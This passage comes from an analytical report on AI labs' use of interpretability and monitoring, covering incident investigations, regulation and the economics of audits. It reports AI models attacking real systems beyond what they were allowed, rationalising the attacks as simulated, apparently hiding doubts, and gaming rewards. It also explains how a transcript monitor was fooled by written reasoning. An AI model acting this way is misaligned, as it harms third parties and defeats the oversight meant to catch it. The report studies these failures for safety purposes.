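| Show each piece of evidence to a fresh copy of the model | Text | The copies read 79% of it as a sign of a real system, against 1% in the original run |
| Add evidence that the system is real, then rerun the model | Text | At one decision, admissions that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of harmful action stayed near 45% |
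| Ask about harm, with or without a promise of privacy | Text | The model admitted possible harm in 27% of private answers and 13% of the others |
| T-lens for words such as "probably" | Activations | Signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions where the model called its surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in matched text |
| NLA for signs that the system is real | Activations | Such signs in 44 of 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated |

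The reruns are the most persuasive evidence. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have become more cautious as the evidence against that belief grew. It expressed more doubt but continued at about the same rate. It reliably abandoned its original plan only when the researchers added an explicit statement that the system was real.

The NLA result is harder to interpret because Anthropic gives no comparable rate for sentences about surroundings that really were simulated. NLAs produce some false statements, so some of the 44 cases (19%) could be errors. The T-lens result has a comparison, but the difference is small, and a model can be unsure about many things besides whether its target is real. Anthropic calls the two results inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down.

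Anthropic also looked for rationalisation in a second case, involving an internal research model. Researchers asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of those 210 answers, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

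That comparison may be too small to mean much. If the second group was the other 15 answers, and both groups had the same underlying rate of about 5%, the researchers would still have found no signs of rationalisation in the second group almost half the time (0.952¹⁵ ≈ 0.48). A phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" might also just describe the text, since the model was writing a justification.

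Anthropic reports no interpretability result for the third case. Claude Opus 4.7 had openly written that its target was a real company, so there was less hidden belief to look for. Text experiments showed that it mostly held back once the researchers made clear it had no permission.

Interpretability therefore supported a conclusion that Anthropic could have reached without it. Anthropic writes that it trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The likely remedy also came from ordinary experiments. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks that reward a model for accepting limits. Another model graded its text for biased reasoning on a 10-point scale where 10 is worst. The average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

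### Which monitors would have worked

Anthropic also ran its monitors on the three main incidents. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse for cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each transcript and would have blocked all three incidents. Anthropic mentions "probe classifier scores" from this test, which suggests that probes were still part of those classifiers in September.

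Anthropic had turned these classifiers off for the exercises, as labs usually do when they measure hacking ability. The classifiers would have stopped each exercise within its first 7,000 tokens, just because the instructions asked for an attack. So Anthropic already had an interpretability tool that could have prevented the harm, but using it would also have prevented the test. The company lacked a monitor that could distinguish an attack on the practice target from an attack on a stranger.

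In the worst incident, a language model monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it too accepted Mythos 5's written claims about a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the same monitor flagged about 50%. A lab can start to address this by running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, before it builds a tool to read activations.

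### What the companies changed

The table sorts the responses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late August. The counts refer to the numbered measures in OpenAI's plan. Anthropic's changes come from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Kind of response | OpenAI, August 26 | Anthropic, August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and security testing | 10 measures, including tighter network limits and stronger isolation | Paused risky tests, moved others to stronger isolation, set rules for outside testers |
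| Ordinary monitoring | 7 measures, including chain-of-thought monitoring of training and tests | Began blocking escape attempts in real time, reviewed more transcripts |
| Training and evaluation | 13 measures | Continued repairing training tasks that reward cheating |
| Incident procedures | 4 measures | Planned an outside review by METR |
| Interpretability | None | One of several methods in the continuing investigation |

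OpenAI doesn't mention reading a model's internals in any of its 34 measures, though some might involve it, such as the "alignment audits" meant to find new kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its new classifier for escape attempts reads text or activations. Interpretability's share of the changes could therefore be somewhat larger than it looks, but both companies relied most on stronger barriers, closer ordinary monitoring and better training.

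These priorities were sensible. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the outside company had blocked internet access as intended. A working barrier stops an agent regardless of what it believes about its surroundings, while an NLA can at best help explain why the agent got past a barrier that failed.

Some of the response also predated the incidents. Anthropic says its transfer of 150 product engineers to security dates from the spring, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as news. In February, Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. The pauses in testing, the real-time classifier and the rules for outside testers were new.

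### Did the incidents cause adoption?

The table compares practice before and after the summer, to see whether new uses of interpretability followed the failures.

| Practice | Before | After | Likely effect of the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring | Mostly internal coding | Extended to training and tests of frontier models | Large |
| Interpretability in OpenAI's training | Not in the monitoring that its report describes | Agreement for Goodfire to analyse training runs | Moderate |
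| Anthropic's probes on live traffic | Screening Fable 5 for cyberattacks since June | Still in use | None visible |
| Anthropic's NLAs | In use for audits before release | Also in use to investigate incidents | They provided new cases for an existing tool |

OpenAI is the better example of an incident leading a lab to use interpretability. Its leaders were talking to Goodfire while OpenAI was still explaining the breaches, and the two companies reached an agreement four months after the attack. Goodfire's main task is to monitor training, which fits OpenAI's finding that cheating and unauthorised probing of its systems had increased during the training of the research model. In September, between the breach and the agreement, Goodfire had used the Hugging Face attack as the opening example for its probes that detect reward hacking.

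However, the August plan is evidence that the breach alone did not lead OpenAI to sign the agreement with Goodfire. OpenAI wrote the plan after weeks of investigation, when the breach mattered most, yet none of its 34 measures explicitly included interpretability. The agreement came later, as part of a wider programme of outside assessment that followed public promises as well as the breach. Altman's interest in Cammarata's research may also have contributed. The breach probably made the agreement happen sooner, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have signed one without it.

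The incidents changed Anthropic's use of interpretability much less. The company already had NLAs and experience using them, so it could apply them to Mythos 5 within weeks. The incidents may still affect which tools Anthropic builds next, since the growing number of investigations was one of Lindsey's reasons for the team's new direction. However, some of that year-long shift must have come before July.

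The severity of the incidents also does not easily explain why the two investigations differed. OpenAI's breach involved hundreds of agents, while each of Anthropic's cases involved one agent working alone, yet only Anthropic is known to have read activations. Anthropic had tools ready and could still run the models. A lab that needs to explain an incident but has no NLA for the model involved, or can no longer run that model, has to rely on the transcripts.

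## What laws and public commitments require

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a lab to use interpretability, let alone to have an NLA ready for such an investigation. They require labs to assess risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but mostly let labs choose their methods. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Operative words | What it means for interpretability |
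|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In effect since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | No mention, but a lab can use it as evidence |
| Safety chapter of the EU's code of practice | A voluntary way to comply with the Act | Evaluators get, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" | Supports access to activations, but doesn't require anyone to read them |
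| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework | No mention, but a lab can put it in its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No mention, as in California |
| US AI Action Plan | Policy document from July 2025 that binds no lab | "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" | Calls for government research funding |

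### The European code

The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can follow the Code of Practice or demonstrate compliance in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

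The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. The passage on activations is in an appendix on what evaluation teams need, and it covers outside evaluators as well as a lab's own staff. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A lab testing whether a model knows how to make a virus could reasonably argue that its evaluators only need to ask the model questions. That argument is harder to make when the lab is testing whether the model is hiding something.

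People with access to activations don't have to use them. The code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, but no interpretability method. Its examples of safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, which a lab could build with probes, and ways to make written reasoning more transparent. After a model goes on the market, labs must give outside evaluators its written reasoning where available, but the code doesn't mention activations at that stage.

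Several duties concern problems that labs have studied with interpretability. Companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. They must tell the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, about important changes in risk, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder to read. After a serious incident, they must describe the outputs that led to it and "the factors that contributed to their generation". An NLA might help with that description, but so might the text experiments that Anthropic found more convincing when it investigated Mythos 5.

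The requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluations could make interpretability compulsory without any change to the code's text. The code defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", a standard it places beyond best practice. If reading activations proved clearly better than reading transcripts at detecting when a model recognizes a test without saying so, a lab that used only transcripts might not meet the requirement. No public comparison has shown this yet. The AI Office would also need someone who knows the research well enough to challenge a lab's choice of method. The experts who led the drafting called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

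### American laws and federal policy

California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. They must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Interpretability might reveal such deception, but the law doesn't require labs to use it. The reporting duty may even discourage labs from looking for deception, because they have nothing to report if they don't find any.

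The words "comply with" give a company's own promises legal force. If a lab's framework promised to run an NLA on 1,000 transcripts before each release, California could fine the lab up to $1 million for failing to do so. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the lab to promise something vaguer. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its main safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin called this framework weaker than the policy and objected that it has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

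Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York both require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. A system card is an obvious place to report interpretability results, but a lab can complete one without them. New York's legislators amended the state's law, the RAISE Act, to follow California's closely, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. ARI, an advocacy group, counts three states with laws on safety frameworks. A federal law could override all of them, and a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law.

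The federal AI Action Plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. Public funding of this kind can reduce the cost of inventing a tool, but it does little to reduce the cost of fitting the tool to each new model and gives labs no new reason to use the tool.

Labs may also face federal demands that outsiders can't see. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had decided not to publish its framework for vetting models before release. The public evidence suggests that federal testing is black-box. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says developers often give its AI testing centre, CAISI, models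 with reduced or no safeguards. This lets testers see what a model can do without refusals, but it doesn't require access to activations.

### Choosing interpretability in order to comply

A rule that doesn't mention interpretability can still lead a lab to use it. For example, a rule might require protection against misuse, and the lab might find that a probe is the cheapest way to provide it.

The best-documented case began with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards, called the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to meet this standard with classifiers that would screen prompts and replies in real time (Anthropic, 2026). One option for slower checks after a reply was to have a small Claude model scan the text and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. The plan did not mention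 activations. The policy created the need for a filter, and Anthropic later used a probe as the filter's first stage, probably because of cost.

Anthropic has also given a policy requirement as its reason for safety work, though not specifically for interpretability. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were releasing *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* "as practice for potential future Responsible Scaling Policy obligations". The policy then required a documented argument about misalignment risk once a model could automate enough AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but published a sabotage risk report anyway, because ruling the threshold out had become too subjective. Such reports give labs a use for interpretability findings, but they can also rest on behavioural tests. No frontier lab has publicly named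 a law as its reason for adopting interpretability.

European fines are large enough to matter in principle. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion is $68 billion annualised, so the maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. An audit programme costing $5 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of that fine by a quarter of a percentage point. In California, where the maximum is $1 million per violation, the programme would have to prevent five violations a year. But the European fine justifies interpretability only if the regulator would accept evidence from activations and reject the best evidence from text. The code lists ordinary tests as acceptable methods, so adding interpretability may currently have almost no legal benefit.

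Laws that bind a lab's customers could matter more. In a 2025 essay, Amodei pointed out that lenders can't use opaque models to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions. A lab that could provide reliable explanations would gain sales, which is a stronger commercial motive than avoiding an unlikely fine. Existing tools don't meet this need. A lender has to give an applicant the real reason for a refusal, and an NLA sometimes invents details.

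### Anthropic's dated goal

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, adding regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Calvin objected that the rewrite also abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that risks were under control. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in effect since July 8.

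In the May version of the roadmap, Anthropic promised that its alignment assessments "will incorporate findings from our interpretability research", with a target date of October 1, 2026. It also promised to test its methods on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and to publish the findings. The company calls the roadmap a "forcing function", a public commitment that pushes its departments to work together.

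On October 19, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had tested its arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It then retired the whole goal while it considered which alignment goals work best. The roadmap now has dated goals for security, misuse safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, but none for interpretability.

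This promise probably had only a small effect on adoption. In 2025, months before the roadmap existed, Anthropic had already recommended making white-box audits standard. The goal may have helped keep the work going when staff were busy with other things. But Anthropic fell short on the tests with misaligned models, which would have given outsiders the best evidence of how far to trust the other results.

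### The aim for 2027

Amodei's 2025 essay set a more ambitious target, that by 2027 interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model. It isn't clear whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of that year. The target is also hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a frontier model's problems.

Anthropic has made progress since then. It says its techniques for describing a model's internal workings in plain language make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Its researchers have used them to find faulty training data and a model's hidden reasoning about graders.

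The available evidence suggests that interpretability is still far from the aim of detecting most problems reliably. On the benchmark with a planted motive, agents with an NLA succeeded in at most 15% of investigations. At a 15% success rate, at least one of five independent investigations would succeed 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵), but the lab would still have to work out which of the five to believe. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before internal use missed the most concerning behaviours, and its investigation of Mythos 5 relied mainly on text. Interpretability is useful now because it detects some problems that other methods miss.

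### Evaluators inside the labs

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

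This kind of access could do more for interpretability than the European code, because an evaluator who works alongside employees could ask for activations while a model is still in training. The pledge doesn't mention activations, though, and an evaluator may not have the skills or software to use them. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In its roadmap, the company promises a proposal by December 15 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including what access the evaluators need. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire goes further because it is specifically about analysing model internals.

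On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
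- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

A lab could use interpretability in any of the first three layers, but none of them calls for it. The accord is voluntary, although its text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to police themselves.

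In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord had advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The resemblance is fairly loose, because an auditor who reviews documents once a year would satisfy the third layer and might never see a model's activations.

The same essay outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Interpretability isn't one of the five, though Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it.

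Interpretability could still benefit from the proposed waiting period. Amodei suggests that a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An audit finished within that time would add no further delay, so L in the adoption inequality would fall to zero. Under the European code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which would fit easily within the waiting period.

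These proposals are far from becoming law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation had largely stalled but could advance once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, even if the White House resists.

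### Would a mandate help?

The case for requiring interpretability is that companies invest in tools they are required to have. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that regulation shapes market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea of such policies, similarly argues that the policies give managers an urgent reason to build a protection, because the company can't train a more dangerous model without it. A legal mandate would guarantee customers for interpretability tools. But regulators would need common tests to compare the tools, and the field has few.

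Anthropic's weapons filter is good evidence that requirements create demand, but it is also a reason for rules not to specify the method. The policy required protection against misuse and let engineers decide how to provide it, so they could later switch to a much cheaper probe. A rule written in 2024 that required text classifiers on all traffic would have prevented that switch. A rule that required SAEs would have forced labs to use a tool that, a year later, performed worse than simple linear probes.

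Amodei argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability was too undeveloped to mandate and that it was unclear what a law should require. He favoured requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues more broadly that legislators should be humble about a technology that nobody fully understands and that may soon be quite different.

A simple calculation shows how a mandated audit could turn into paperwork. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has a hidden motive, and the audit would find it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden motive is

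(0.02 × 0.85) / (0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98) ≈ 1.7%

The lab would have complied with the law but learned almost nothing. If the audit worked 90% of the time, a clean result would reduce the chance to 0.2%.

Long reports don't solve this problem. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

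A law could require labs to measure how well their audits work. Independent evaluators could plant hidden problems in copies of a model, keep them secret from the lab and publish the share that the lab finds. If a lab found only 15%, customers and regulators would know that a clean audit was weak evidence that a model had no hidden problems. Labs could use any method, so interpretability would spread only if it improved their scores. Anthropic's shortfall on its own tests with misaligned models suggests that voluntary promises may not be enough to make labs measure their audits this way.

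Such a rule would need competent evaluators, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued about a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would test models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the agency's staffing. The institute thinks that, with roughly five frontier labs to cover, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

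Lawmakers could also require labs to keep any model involved in a serious incident in working order. That would prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face case, where investigators could no longer run the main model. The European code requires companies to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but not the model itself. A model with 3 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 6,000 gigabytes, which would cost about $120 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. Keeping compatible software would cost more, and the lab would have to protect a dangerous model from theft the whole time.

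## Why companies facing similar costs and laws differ

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use interpretability in much the same way for live monitoring, but apparently not for audits and investigations. Published methods, chip prices and laws are unlikely to explain this difference, because the three companies can read each other's papers, face similar costs and all signed the European code.

The table classifies each use as research, single use or routine, and gives the date of the latest disclosure. "Nothing disclosed" means the company published a detailed account of such work without mentioning interpretability. "Not assessed" means nobody has checked the company's publications for this comparison, so the cell is not evidence either way.

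| Company | Live monitoring | Training | Audits before release | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Routine (September 2026) | Single use, probably repeated (June 2026) | Between single use and routine (November 2026) | Single use (September 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Routine (January 2026) | Not assessed | Research (December 2025) | Not assessed |
| OpenAI | Apparently routine on internal traffic, unclear for customers (October 2026) | Pilot agreed with Goodfire (November 2026) | Research (2026) | Nothing disclosed (August 2026) |
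| Meta | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| xAI | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Leading Chinese developers | Research at Alibaba Cloud (2026), others not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The evidence comes from only three companies, so an explanation could fit all of them by chance. Meta would be an especially useful fourth case because it refused to sign the European code. If Meta used interpretability as much as the companies that signed, the code would be an unlikely cause.

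### Where the companies agree

Anthropic and Google both screen live traffic with a probe backed by a language model, though Google's probe reads only one middle layer of the model. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026, points out that both systems look for users who misuse a model, not models that misbehave on their own.

OpenAI uses probes for the second problem. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) lists "Layer 0: activation probes" as the first stage of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The later stages are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The probes presumably decide what the reviewer reads, as in the cascades at Anthropic and Google.

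OpenAI had a financial reason to add a cheap first stage to its monitoring. In March, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, a language model, to review its coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company has since extended monitoring to all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work for customers, "with significant compute cost". If using a language model to review all traffic adds 20% to compute, a probe that passes on only 5.5% of the traffic would cut that increase to about 1.1%. OpenAI says the customer system parallels the internal one, but it is unclear whether customers' traffic goes through the probes.

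### Why silence doesn't prove absence

OpenAI's August plan didn't explicitly include interpretability, but two months later the company had probes in its internal monitoring. It either added them in that time or already had them and didn't mention them, so anyone who concluded in September that OpenAI didn't use interpretability might have been wrong.

Suppose that half of all labs use probes, and that a lab with probes has an even chance of saying so. If a lab says nothing, the chance that it uses them is

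(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 33%

If labs with probes mention them only a fifth of the time, the chance that a silent lab has them rises to 44%, so an outsider can infer very little from silence. A lab may stay quiet to avoid helping attackers, and it may also keep a debugging method secret so that competitors can't copy it.

The companies also differ in how much they publish, which probably accounts for part of the gap between Anthropic and the others in the table. Anthropic describes its audits at great length, while Google announced its deployed probes in a couple of sentences.

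### OpenAI's own research

OpenAI had interpretability researchers. By 2024 they had trained a very large sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-4, and in 2025 they used SAEs to study emergent misalignment. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that the same thing could happen with other kinds of bad training data and when reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning.

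To find the cause, they compared the model's SAE features before and after the harmful training. For each feature j, this amounts to calculating

Δⱼ = (average fⱼ after training) − (average fⱼ before training)

Several of the features that became more active seemed to represent a type of character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that models learn such "personas" from their training text, and that some are careless or misleading. The feature for a toxic persona had the strongest effect. Steering a normal model towards it made the model misbehave, and the feature's activity helped predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

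A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. The researchers tried to restore each one by steering at every token:

h → h + 0.4 × m × v/‖v‖

Here v is the feature's direction and m is the median length of the model's activations. If m is 50, steering adds a vector of length 20. Steering with several of these features made the misaligned models behave well again, but suppressing many of the most effective ones did little to make the original model misbehave. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve losing some features as well as gaining others, and a monitor that tracked only the toxic persona might miss part of the problem.

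A lab could use this method to check every fine-tuned model before release, but OpenAI isn't publicly known to do so. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. The monitoring may include probes, but none of the three is specifically about interpretability.

One likely reason is that the models' text already revealed much of this problem. The researchers had caused the misalignment deliberately, and anyone could see it by asking the model a few questions. Some of the misaligned reasoning models wrote that they were playing a "bad boy persona". Probes also take fewer resources than SAEs to fit to each new model, which may be why OpenAI's monitoring starts with probes.

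The method may also not have worked well enough on the cases that worried OpenAI most. Henry quotes the Google DeepMind interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve agents, complicated environments and long written reasoning. The 2025 research was mostly about short answers to questions.

OpenAI has also lost some of the people who could have turned the research into a routine tool. Dan Mossing, the contact for the 2025 paper, is probably the same Dan Mossing who worked on Anthropic's NLA paper (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues). Cammarata went to Goodfire, which says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

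### What might explain the differences

Anthropic's leaders have favoured interpretability from the start. Chris Olah, one of its founders, previously led interpretability research at OpenAI, and Amodei has argued for the field in public. Their support probably explains why Anthropic could work on SAEs and then NLAs for years before either had a practical use. It is a much weaker explanation for live monitoring, because Google deployed probes without a founder known for championing the field, and linear probes are much older and simpler than the tools Anthropic's leaders are known for supporting.

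An in-house team also needs to work closely with the people who train and serve the models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model taken during its later training. That requires access to a model well before it is finished. At Google, the researchers who tested probes also helped deploy them in Gemini. OpenAI's experience suggests that having a team isn't enough, since its 2025 research didn't visibly lead to a routine audit. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because a lab that already wants to use interpretability will put its researchers close to production.

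OpenAI's earlier reliance on chain-of-thought monitoring better explains its late start. OpenAI has called this monitoring "a practical safeguard today rather than a speculative one". A lab that trusts such monitoring expects a probe to find few extra cases, so it has less reason to build one.

Trust in written reasoning as a way to monitor models has weakened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Models that were better at predicting text, and some with different architectures, did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect written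 reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

OpenAI disclosed its probes, this study and the agreement with Goodfire within 18 days, which fits the idea that it turned to activations as text became less reliable, but publication dates are only a rough guide to when a company made its decisions. Anthropic and Google also monitor written reasoning, so relying on it doesn't stop a lab from using interpretability. The labs probably differ in how heavily they rely on written reasoning.

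Debugging could also give labs a commercial reason to use interpretability. A lab that can trace a fault to its training data might avoid repeating an expensive run. Anthropic used an NLA to trace such a fault when Claude Opus 4.6 answered in the wrong language, and Goodfire's work for OpenAI includes debugging. But every lab has faulty training data, so all of them have this motive. It explains unequal adoption only if some labs are better than others at debugging without interpretability, or if some use interpretability for debugging without disclosing it. No lab has published an estimate of how much money interpretability has saved it.

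Reputation is harder to separate from belief. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) sympathises with cynics who see Anthropic's warnings about its models as marketing, but argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it pursue its business so aggressively. System cards full of interpretability results are good publicity for a company that wants customers to see it as careful. But Anthropic has also published findings that make its models look worse, such as signs that Claude Mythos 5 privately doubted its own excuse for an attack. A company interested only in its image could have left those out. Reputation probably affects how much a lab publishes more than which tools it uses.

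### Building or buying

A lab without suitable tools can develop them or pay a supplier. Fitting and running the tool costs about the same either way, so the choice depends mostly on the cost of inventing it, I. If a supplier spreads that cost equally over k customers, buying is cheaper when

I/k + M + A < I

where M is the supplier's profit from each customer and A is the cost of giving it access to the model. Suppose a tool costs $10 million to invent, the supplier has five customers and it makes $2 million from each. Buying then saves $6 million before the cost of access. If a leak of the lab's weights and methods would cost it $10 billion, an extra 0.06% chance of a leak wipes out the whole saving. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a lab might spend more to build a tool itself.

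A supplier needs activations, and usually the weights that produce them. A lab can reduce the risk of sharing these by having the supplier's staff and software work inside the lab, so that the weights never leave. OpenAI plans to do this with its outside assessors, and its protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These precautions take staff time, and tight restrictions can prevent outsiders from doing useful work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports, as Mowshowitz does, that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

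Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, so OpenAI is letting a company partly owned by a close competitor examine its models. Buying Goodfire outright would have removed that conflict, but the reported price was over $5 billion, more than four times the February valuation of $1.25 billion given in SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Other frontier labs would probably have stopped giving Goodfire access once OpenAI owned it. OpenAI would then have had to pay for all further development alone, losing the main financial advantage of an outside supplier.

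Developers that publish their weights can benefit from outside research without paying for it or sharing any more secrets. Goodfire built its reward-hacking probes for three Chinese models without inside access, and anyone else with enough chips can do similar work. A closed lab can use the published methods too, but someone with access to its models still has to fit and test the probes on them.

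OpenAI now seems to be combining the two approaches, using probes in its own monitoring system while Goodfire's researchers analyse its training runs. This division makes sense because a live probe has to work inside the lab's serving software, which few outsiders know well, whereas an outside specialist can analyse a training run from saved checkpoints without slowing anything down.
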